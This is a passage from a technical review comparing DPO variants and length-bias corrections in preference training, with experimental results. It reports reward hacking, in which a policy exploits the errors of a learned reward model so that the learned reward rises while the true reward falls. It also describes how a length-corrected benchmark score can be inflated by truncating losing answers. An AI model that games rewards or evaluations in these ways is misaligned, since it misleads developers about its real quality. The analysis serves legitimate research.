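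Fisch and colleagues tested the idea on data with a deliberate length bias. They relabelled TL;DR with an "oracle" reward model and chose training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set and scored its summaries with the oracle, which tends to score longer summaries higher.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did better. Ordinary DPO with the KL penalty added did not outperform the distillation methods, so the reward model seems to have mattered more than the penalty.

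The ensemble succeeded because, on data where shorter summaries usually won, the trained model often agreed most closely with a reward model trained on a subset where longer ones won. But Fisch and colleagues could build such subsets only because they knew that length was the problem. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. The evidence that the pessimistic form helps with unidentified biases is therefore weak.

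### Does preference strength help?

Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which the company first used to train Nemotron-4 340B, fits βh to a scaled reward difference cΔr with either a squared or a logistic loss. The logistic form uses the probability σ(cΔr) as a soft label in the DPO loss. Both forms have the same target, but the logistic gradient weight, σ(cΔr) − σ(z), never exceeds 1. With c = 1, a reward difference of 10 gives a starting weight of 20 under the squared loss and 0.5 under the logistic one.

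Sun and colleagues compared these losses by treating the scores from Nemotron-4-340B's reward model as the true rewards. They used these scores both to label the training answers and to evaluate the results. They started from fine-tuned Llama 3 models and measured each trained model's win rate against its starting model on held-out prompts.

| Training | Source of labels or rewards | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
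| DPO, fixed pairs | True judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Logistic RPO, fixed pairs | True judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared RPO, fixed pairs | True judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Logistic RPO, online | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared RPO, online | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Logistic RPO, online | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Squared RPO, online | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

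On fixed pairs, knowing the exact reward differences gave no advantage over plain labels, and the squared loss that REBEL uses did clearly worse than DPO. The test suited DPO, because the labels contained no mistakes and the chosen answer was always the best of several. Reward differences might have helped with noisier or closer pairs. Still, the result counts against the idea that lost preference strength is a major weakness of DPO on a fixed dataset.

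It also seems to conflict with the Llama test, where REBEL's first round slightly outperformed DPO on the same pairs. The choice of β may be one reason. For the squared loss, Sun and colleagues searched between 0.003 and 0.1, a range in which finite targets can limit how far training separates the two responses in a pair. Gao and colleagues used 10⁻⁶.

Repeating the training over several rounds helped more than changing the loss. In three rounds of offline DPO on the 8B model, with new answers and new labels from the true judge each time, the win rate rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%. Much of REBEL's gain over ordinary DPO may likewise come from its repeated rounds of training.

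### Flaws that pass through the reward model

Outside such experiments, the reward model usually learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would have used, so REBEL can inherit their faults. In the earlier case of a 90% preference with 10% of labels flipped, a reward model that fits the labels leads REBEL to the same gap as DPO. At β = 0.1, that gap is 15.2, instead of the 22.0 that unflipped labels would give.

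An isolated wrong label is less of a problem for REBEL. DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers in the wrong direction, but a reward model trained on many similar pairs may still score the better answer higher, and REBEL would then train in the right direction. This averaging over similar pairs probably explains why distillation from one reward model helped in Fisch and colleagues' tests, even though the reward model learned from the same biased sample.

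Averaging cannot remove an error that many labels share. Suppose annotators favour longer answers by the equivalent of 0.002 points of reward per token, and one answer is 200 tokens longer but truly 0.3 points worse. A reward model that fits their choices will score it 0.1 points better. At β = 0.1, the target gap should be −3 but is +1. Each round of the loop then adds to the error, because it starts from a model that writes longer answers and the same reward model scores them again. DPO on a fixed dataset learns the bias too, but it doesn't generate new examples of it.

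The last two rows of the table above show how much the quality of the reward model can matter. When the reward model was trained on the preference pairs, online training barely improved on the starting model, while DPO on the same pairs won 70–82% of comparisons. The learned reward kept rising during training while the true reward fell. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

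REBEL's summarisation results show that this isn't inevitable. The reward model there was also trained on preference data, yet REBEL beat DPO by about 10–16 points with GPT-4 as the judge. Summaries of at most 53 tokens leave less room for exploitation than open-ended chat, and the penalty γ kept the model near its starting point. Sun and colleagues also used a basic recipe for their reward model and left better ones to future work. They advise training online when a strong reward model or a reliable automatic check is available. When there are only human labels, and enough money to collect more, they recommend several rounds of offline training, each with new preference data.

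## How does DPO learn to prefer long answers, and how is that corrected?

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers than the ones they learned from, for two reasons. Annotators and AI judges pick the longer answer slightly more often, so the labels favour length. The DPO loss also sums log-ratios over every token, so a difference in length can change the margin z even when the two answers are equally good. R-DPO counteracts the bias in the labels, while SamPO, LD-DPO and length-normalised DPO change how the loss counts tokens.

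### How much longer the answers become

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH and TL;DR, where chosen answers are only 5–8% longer than rejected ones. The trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many fell well outside the data's range of lengths. Answers grew longer as β fell, which is expected if β keeps the model near the reference. But KL divergence and length were only weakly correlated across the runs, so distance from the reference doesn't fully explain the added length.

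Most of the growth in length came early. On HH at β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled within the first tenth of a pass over the data. The win rate as judged by GPT-4 peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly teaches the model to write longer answers, which GPT-4 also rates higher, and then fails to teach it subtler features of good answers.

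Park and colleagues traced DPO's length bias to answers unlike those in the dataset, where reward hacking also tends to arise in RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model, so they examined its implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained models wrote.

Some of that correlation would appear in any trained model, though. A model tends to write tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference does, so the log-ratios of its own tokens are positive on average (the average is a KL divergence, which can't be negative). The implicit reward of a longer answer sums more of these log-ratios, so it will usually be higher even if the model learned nothing about length from training. The doubling in length is therefore better evidence of the problem than the correlation.

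### How length moves the margin

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that biased labels only partly explain why DPO learns to prefer long answers. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05 relative to the reference model. A chosen answer of 300 tokens then has a log-ratio of 15, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 5. The gap is h = 10, so at β = 0.1 the margin is z = 1. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31 even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

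If the shorter answer is the chosen one, the same change gives z = −1 and raises the loss. Without learning about quality, training can only lower the loss on such a pair by making every token less probable.

Lu and colleagues tested this on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each set and on the full data, with DPO and with their corrected loss, SamPO. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, on which the model averaged 49.7% before this training.

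| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| All pairs | 52.0% | 52.8% |

When the chosen answers were short, DPO lowered the model's accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, from 37% to 6%. The likely reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that making every token less probable lowers the loss on these pairs but would also damage the model. SamPO used the same labels and avoided nearly all the harm, so the labels can't be the only problem. However, the test measured accuracy, so it provides less evidence about how long the answers became.

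Lu and colleagues also write that pairs with an inflated margin contribute more to the gradient. But DPO's gradient weight, σ(−z), shrinks as the margin grows, so any extra influence must come from the number of tokens. A 300-token answer adds 300 terms to the gradient, compared with 100 for a 100-token answer.

Wei Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer a more formal argument in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the two derivatives are inversely proportional to the probabilities. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so this suggests that DPO pushes them much harder. But training adjusts the network's parameters, and a parameter's effect on an answer's probability is proportional to that probability. The two factors cancel, leaving equal and opposite pushes on the two log-probabilities,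 so the token-counting argument is more convincing.

### Judges like long answers too

Most tests of these methods use a language model as the judge, and the judge may share the bias that the method is meant to remove. In AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with one of its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much length matters in this test. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise.

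Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which

log-odds of a win = θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + d.

Here θ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so making a very long answer even longer adds little. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate (called "length-corrected" in the results for REBEL and other methods).

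With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Claude 3 Opus, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were nearly twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

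The correction isn't perfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29% by asking for different lengths. A developer could also cheat by truncating answers that would lose anyway, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues raised GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9% this way, and a penalty on large values of φ only brought the score down to 12.2%. The regression also counts every benefit of length as bias, even when the extra detail is useful.

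Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. Before any preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% in Lu and colleagues' tests, 26.0% in *SimPO* and 38.3% in Liu and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues used a different version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

These tests do not correct Arena-Hard scores for length. *SimPO* reports that contrastive preference optimisation (unrelated to the constrained version discussed earlier) sometimes beat SimPO on this benchmark. Its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, which may have helped it.

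### R-DPO charges for each token

Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) starts from the RLHF goal and subtracts a penalty of α for every token, so the quantity to maximise becomes

average of r(x, y) − α|y| − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The derivation then runs as it does for DPO. Solving for the reward leaves an extra α|y| for each answer, and the loss becomes

−log σ(z + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

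The bonus for a longer chosen answer accounts for the part of the annotator's choice that length explains, so the model has less to learn from the pair. At z = 0 and α = 0.01, the gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12 if the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.88 if it is 200 tokens shorter.

R-DPO can remove a simple label bias exactly. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of REBEL, annotators favour longer answers by the equivalent of 0.002 points of reward per token. One answer is 200 tokens longer than the other but truly 0.3 points worse, so the annotators' labels imply a margin of +0.1 in its favour. R-DPO with α = 0.002 subtracts 0.4 and recovers the true margin, −0.3.

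A larger α penalises length itself. At α = 0.01, an answer 200 tokens longer needs a reward 2 points higher, equivalent to an 88% preference, before the model gains anything from the extra length. Nobody knows the true bias in a real dataset, so developers tune α by trial. The right value also depends on the typical length of answers. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues used up to 0.01 on HH but as much as 0.5 on TL;DR, where answers are short and a difference of ten tokens is large.

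In their tests, R-DPO's answers were much closer in length to the supervised fine-tuned model's than DPO's were. At the same β, R-DPO's win rate was slightly higher than DPO's on HH and slightly lower on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 favours long answers, matching DPO with shorter ones is a good result.

A developer could also shorten DPO's answers by raising β, but the model would then learn less from the data. Park and colleagues compared R-DPO at a low β with DPO at β = 0.5. The answers were about equally long, but R-DPO's win rate was close to 20% better on HH and 15% better on TL;DR. In a longer run on HH with α = 0.1, R-DPO kept improving for two passes over the data. It ended with a higher win rate than DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

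These experiments used one small model and two datasets. The gains were less impressive in *SimPO*, which tested R-DPO on four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above it.

### SamPO counts equal numbers of tokens

SamPO removes the arithmetic advantage of length without changing the preference labels. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SamPO picks 100 tokens at random from the chosen answer and adds up only their log-ratios. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. In the example where every token's log-ratio was 0.05, both sums are now 5 and the margin is zero.

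On average over the random draws, this is equivalent to taking the difference between the two answers' average log-ratios per token and multiplying it by the length of the shorter answer. Lu and colleagues also tried computing these averages directly and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers, a version they call DPO-SANorm. They prefer sampling because averaging hides the variation between tokens.

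The table shows their results on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. (They call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", although it doesn't divide anything by length.)

| Method | Tulu 2 13B: win rate | Tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 262 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.8% | 336 | 31.3% | 375 |
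| DPO-SANorm | 14.5% | 283 | – | – |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

The win rates are length-controlled. On Tulu 2, DPO added 110 tokens to the average answer and SamPO added 77, so sampling prevented only about 30% of the growth. Much of the rest probably comes from the labels, which SamPO doesn't correct. R-DPO made the answers shorter than they were before training but lost some quality. On Llama 3, DPO didn't lengthen the answers, possibly because Meta had already trained that model extensively on preferences.

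SamPO doesn't always produce shorter answers than DPO. On HH, Pythia-2.8B wrote 113 tokens on average with SamPO and 250 with DPO, and SamPO had the higher win rate over the starting model (82.8% against 74.5%). On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer (70 tokens against 54) and won slightly more often.

Lu and colleagues also hired 30 annotators to judge a 72-billion-parameter model on reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play. The annotators rated 78% of its answers acceptable after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either method was applied. This supports SamPO without relying on GPT-4 as the judge, although the annotators only chose between "incorrect" and "acceptable".

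### LD-DPO discounts the extra tokens

LD-DPO (length-desensitised DPO), from Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. If m is that length and pᵢ is the probability of an answer's i-th token, the method replaces the longer answer's log-probability with

Σ log pᵢ (for i ≤ m) + α · Σ log pᵢ (for i > m).

This α is a different parameter from the α in R-DPO. At α = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, and at α = 0 it depends only on the first m tokens.

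If the code discounts the trained model's log-probabilities but not the reference model's, pairs whose answers differ in length start with a nonzero margin. For example, if the chosen answer has 200 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1, then at α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the pair starts with a margin of 10 and has almost no influence on training. If the rejected answer is the longer one, the margin starts at −10 and the pair's weight is close to 1. With the same discount on both models, every pair starts at zero, as in DPO.

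Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six models. The table shows two of the models, again with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The first is a Llama 3 base model that they fine-tuned themselves.

| Method | Llama-3-8B base: win rate | Tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 167 | 38.3% | 326 |
| DPO | 12.6% | 235 | 40.2% | 393 |
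| R-DPO | 12.2% | 155 | 41.1% | 318 |
| SimPO | 10.0% | 194 | 39.1% | 374 |
| SamPO | 14.6% | 200 | 40.8% | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% | 144 | 44.0% | 308 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models, and its answers were 8–39% shorter than DPO's. But Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO and list only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO, so some of its lead may come from better tuning. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about the same with LD-DPO as with DPO (28.0% against 27.6%) and wrote 13% fewer tokens.

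Discounting only the longer chosen answers, or only the longer rejected ones, gave about half of the reduction in length. Discounting the rejected ones shortened the model's answers even though the chosen answer in those pairs is already the shorter one. Ordinary DPO can satisfy such pairs by making the long answer less probable, without making the model any more likely to write the short one.

The best α was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are less affected by length. Three models are too few to establish that, but ignoring the extra tokens completely was not the best setting for any of them.

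### SimPO averages and drops the reference

SimPO makes the largest change. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the trained model, with no reference model, and its loss is

−log σ(β · log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − β · log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ).

An answer's average log-probability is close to the quantity that guides the model when it writes, so using it as the reward removes the mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the model's probabilities. *SimPO* reports that the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

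The margin γ works like the offset in offset DPO but is the same for every pair. At β = 2 and γ = 1, both within the recommended ranges, the argument of the sigmoid reaches zero when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's. The chosen answer's typical token is then about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Training continues to widen the difference after that, but the gradient shrinks as the difference grows.

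Without a reference model, dividing each answer's log-probability by its length becomes essential. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 300-token answer starts 200 below a 100-token one. When the longer answer is the chosen one, training on summed log-probabilities has to raise its probability enormously to close that gap. Removing each part of SimPO in turn gave the following length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

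| Version | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without dividing by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO wrote long, repetitive text. The correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for this version, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. The last figure is about the same as before preference training. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean longer answers, since DPO's were about as long as standard SimPO's and sometimes slightly shorter.

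As the margin γ rises, SimPO ranks more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate peaks and then falls. A large γ also lowers the probability of the chosen answers, and eventually the model's writing degenerates.

Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. A developer can get the same memory saving with DPO by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. However, nothing in SimPO's loss ties the model to its starting point. The KL divergence stayed reasonably low with a small learning rate and varied data, but *SimPO* warns that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

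Lu and colleagues found a similar result on small models. After SimPO training on HH, Pythia-2.8B's answers averaged 15 tokens. In one example, it answered "Sure!" where the preferred reply was "I'll give you the links". GPT-4 still preferred these answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so judges don't always reward length. On TL;DR, the win rate was only 33%, and some of the summaries were ungrammatical.

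### Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference

Length-normalised DPO takes the averaging from SimPO but keeps the reference model and leaves out γ. If a_w and a_l are the log-ratios of the two answers, the loss is

−log σ(β(a_w/|y_w| − a_l/|y_l|)).

β has to be much larger than usual because the averages are small. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses β = 5 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. On a pair of 50-token answers, that equals ordinary DPO at β = 0.1. On a pair of 500-token answers it equals DPO at β = 0.01, so long answers can move much further from the reference.

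The table shows the gradient weight under each method that keeps the reference model, for the earlier pair with answers of 300 and 100 tokens, where every token's log-ratio is 0.05. All methods but the last use β = 0.1. R-DPO uses α = 0.01, and LD-DPO uses α = 0.5 and applies its discount to both models.

| Method | Weight if the longer answer is chosen | Weight if the shorter answer is chosen |
|---|---|---|
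| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| R-DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| LD-DPO | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| SamPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SamPO and length-normalised DPO correctly treat the pair as one from which the model has learned nothing yet. LD-DPO goes halfway towards this treatment. R-DPO moves in the opposite direction because it is designed to give less weight to choices that the annotators' preference for length could explain.

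Of the corrections for length bias, developers have most visibly adopted length-normalised DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO outperformed the starting checkpoint overall, so the developers tuned it further and used it for the final models. That tuning makes the choice reasonable for their recipe, but the comparison isn't a controlled test of length bias.

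Djuhera and colleagues followed this recommendation, using β = 5 for seven of the eight models they trained. They also describe ordinary DPO as "inherently length-normalized", which seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' argument. Both are partly right. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability cancels the large initial difference in log-probability between long and short answers, which is why DPO does better than SimPO without length normalisation. But it doesn't cancel the changes during training, which still add up over tokens.

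More recently, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used length normalisation to train Qwen3.5-4B on 549 of the 647 preference pairs it built. Of the 647 pairs, 447 concerned style, and without the normalisation a model could have won those on length alone. Dividing by length didn't stop the probabilities of rejected answers from collapsing. The typical token in a rejected answer became about 1.2 million times less probable than under the reference model, while a separate term in the loss kept the chosen answers near their original probability.

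*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found that length normalisation worked better on AlpacaEval with an added term that maintains the answers' probability. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to its method, which weights some tokens more than others, clearly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that the change also reduced the effective β, so the drop may reflect poor tuning more than a flaw in normalisation.

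### Some prompts need long answers

A proof, a program or a comparison of treatments may need several hundred tokens, and annotators are then right to prefer the fuller answer. Any correction for length therefore risks teaching the model to leave out useful information.

This objection applies most strongly to R-DPO because it uses the same penalty per token for every prompt. The penalty depends on the difference in length between two answers to the same prompt, so R-DPO doesn't penalise a subject just because all its answers are long. But where good answers are longer than bad ones, it gives correct labels less weight. If the chosen answer to a maths problem is 200 tokens longer because it shows working that the rejected answer skips, α = 0.01 removes three quarters of the pair's initial weight.

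SamPO and length-normalised DPO don't penalise length, so the model can still learn from a label that detail is good. But they can weaken or lose the signal from one crucial sentence in a long answer. Length normalisation averages that sentence with hundreds of ordinary tokens, and SamPO may leave it out of the sample. LD-DPO discounts the last tokens of the longer answer, which in a worked solution include the final answer. Those tokens evidently carried some real preference, since α = 0, which ignores them entirely, was never the best setting.

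Many prompts leave the right answer length ambiguous. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating a length limit in the prompt during both training and evaluation. Its method, LIFT-DPO, trains a model on preference data with these limits added to the prompts. The model can then follow a user's length limit, and an evaluator can check whether it did. This works only when someone specifies a length, which most users don't do.

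### Lists, formatting and other habits of style

Researchers have studied length more than other biases of style, partly because it is easy to count. Dubois and colleagues note that AI judges also respond to lists and tend to favour their own output. In a small check with three judges, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. All three judges still ranked the five tested models in the same order.

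Human votes only partly solve the problem. Park and colleagues write that users often rate a well-formatted, eloquent answer higher even when it is less helpful. Dubois and colleagues suspect that voters on Chatbot Arena also pay attention to surface features.

SamPO and averaging can't correct a preference for bullet points, because that bias comes from the labels and not from the number of tokens. R-DPO's derivation extends to other features. Replacing |y| with the number of list items would penalise each item, and an extra term in the AlpacaEval regression could remove the effect of lists from the scores. Neither Park and colleagues nor Dubois and colleagues tested these extensions. Both extensions require someone to identify the bias and measure it, which is harder for a confident tone or a flattering opening than for a list.

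## Which variant does best under equal conditions?

When one team trains the same model on the same data with each loss, the variants usually differ much less than the papers introducing them suggest. Most of those papers compare a new method with DPO under conditions no other paper uses.

The earlier results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how much those conditions matter. After DPO training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 23.2% to 44.9%, depending on the team. This 22-point spread is larger than almost any improvement over DPO claimed for a variant. The ranking of two methods can also change, as when SimPO beat DPO by 8.1 points in Lu and colleagues' tests but lost by 1.1 in Liu and colleagues'.

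Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, as may have happened in the tests of LD-DPO and REBEL. A well-tuned method can beat a badly tuned one even if the two losses are equally good. Differences in software, such as the faults in early versions of TRL's IPO loss, also affect the results.

### Twenty losses on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 other losses in oxRL, a framework that keeps the model, data, optimiser and evaluation the same and changes only the loss. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, five times with each loss. The training data were preference pairs generated through self-play on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Each trained model then answered 1,319 test problems.

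| Loss | Description in the study | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Includes supervised fine-tuning | 53.9% | 0.6 |
| DPOP | Preference-weighted | 53.6% | 1.8 |
| SPPO | Self-play | 52.6% | 1.5 |
| IPO | Squared loss | 52.4% | 0.8 |
| CalDPO | Calibrated margin | 52.2% | 1.6 |
| CPO | Contrastive | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| GPO | Generalised | 51.0% | 2.4 |
| RobustDPO | Distributionally robust | 50.9% | 2.1 |
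| CDPO | Conservative | 50.7% | 1.9 |
| KTO | Unpaired labels | 50.5% | 2.1 |
| Hinge | Hinge loss | 49.9% | 2.4 |
| DPO | Logistic loss | 49.8% | 2.3 |
| ODPO | Online DPO | 48.4% | 3.2 |
| APO | Anchored | 48.1% | 2.7 |
| EXO | Exponentiated gradient | 47.5% | 2.9 |
| FocalPO | Focal loss | 47.0% | 3.3 |
| RDPO | Robust divergence penalty | 46.8% | 2.5 |
| BetaDPO | Adaptive β | 45.8% | 4.3 |
| AlphaPO | Alpha-divergence | 41.7% | 5.1 |
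| SimPO | Length-normalised, no reference | 38.2% | 2.1 |

Li tested each difference from DPO with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the scores behind them vary equally. With 19 tests, about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.26%. No loss beat DPO at that threshold. ORPO came closest, with p = 0.013, or 1.3%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it scored 11.5 points lower.

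This doesn't show that the other losses are equally good. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points for both DPO and the loss compared with it, that loss would have to beat DPO by about six points to pass the corrected test. Li writes that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. With this much variation, reaching that 80% chance would take about 80 runs per loss, even without the correction.

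A bug also makes the tests less reliable. Each seed should have put the training examples in a different order, but the software used the same order every time. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with identical training losses. The runs' accuracies still varied, and the paper doesn't explain why. The standard deviations in the table may therefore not measure the variation between independent training runs, which a t-test requires.

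Li fixed the bug and retrained the 1.5B model three times with each of five methods. DPO now averaged 49.1%, KTO 51.2% and IPO 52.2%. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Every IPO run beat every DPO run. Three runs per method are few, but they are cleaner evidence than the large table and suggest that the loss can matter. Li summarises the effect of changing the loss as about one point. That is close to IPO's 1.2-point lead over DPO in the original runs, but its lead in the corrected runs was 3.2 points.

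Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions reached 54.4% in the corrected runs, more than any preference loss. This may help explain why ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and DPOP are at the top of the table, since both have effects similar to supervised fine-tuning. ORPO includes a supervised term, and DPOP, at least in its published form, penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Online reinforcement learning did better than all of these methods, at 58.0%.

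Some labels in the table do not identify a method clearly enough to support conclusions about it. "RDPO" could mean robust DPO or length-regularised DPO, but its description, a robust divergence penalty, fits neither. "RobustDPO" is distributionally robust, so it may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for a known flip rate. "ODPO" means online DPO here but offset DPO elsewhere, and "GPO" is a family of losses rather than a single one. The results for IPO, SimPO and conservative DPO are easier to interpret.

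SimPO's poor result may be partly due to its settings. Li says each variant used its published defaults, but the configuration table lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With these values, the argument of the sigmoid reaches zero only when the chosen answer's typical token is about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, compared with 1.65 times in the earlier example with recommended settings. In Li's runs, SimPO would have kept pushing nearly every pair apart at close to full strength.

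The data also had few of the faults that most of the variants are designed to correct. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so mistaken preferences should be rare if correctness decided the labels. Li added no label errors and did not test for length bias. The results therefore can't show whether a loss designed for noisy labels improves on DPO when labels are noisy. The study has a single author and covers a single family of models.

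### SimPO's move from last to first

Li also trained larger Qwen models with a few methods. In the table below, the strict score requires the answer in a set format, and the flexible score accepts other formats. The 1.5B figures come from the corrected runs.

| Training | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
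| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

On the strict score, SimPO went from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, and supervised fine-tuning went from first to last. Li concludes that tests on small models don't predict which method will do best on a larger one.

The reversal did occur in these runs, but the evidence for SimPO's first place is weak. It beat DPO by 26 of the 1,319 problems. The 7B runs predate the bug fix, so repeating them with another seed added no information, and each method effectively had one run. On the flexible score, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. This looser scoring rule can give a lower score if it picks up the wrong number from text after the answer, which probably happened here. Li also attributes much of the reversal to formatting.

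Li also trained the 7B models differently from the small ones, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. At 3B, Li tried both LoRA and full training and found similar results, which makes model size the likelier cause of the reversal. But the 3B scores are hard to interpret. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% on the strict measure and 62.9% on the flexible one. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the strict score and SimPO lowered it, while all three cut the flexible score to 41–44%.

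The choice of method hardly mattered outside the task used for training. At 1.5B parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the trained models also scored within half a point of one another.

Li cites a much larger benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025) by Spangher and colleagues, which compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. It used one model size, so, as Li points out, it could not have detected a change in the algorithms' ranking between sizes.

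### Eight losses, each with its own tuning

Comparing losses at a single default setting can favour one over another. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning, then trained on preference pairs from TL;DR or UltraFeedback.

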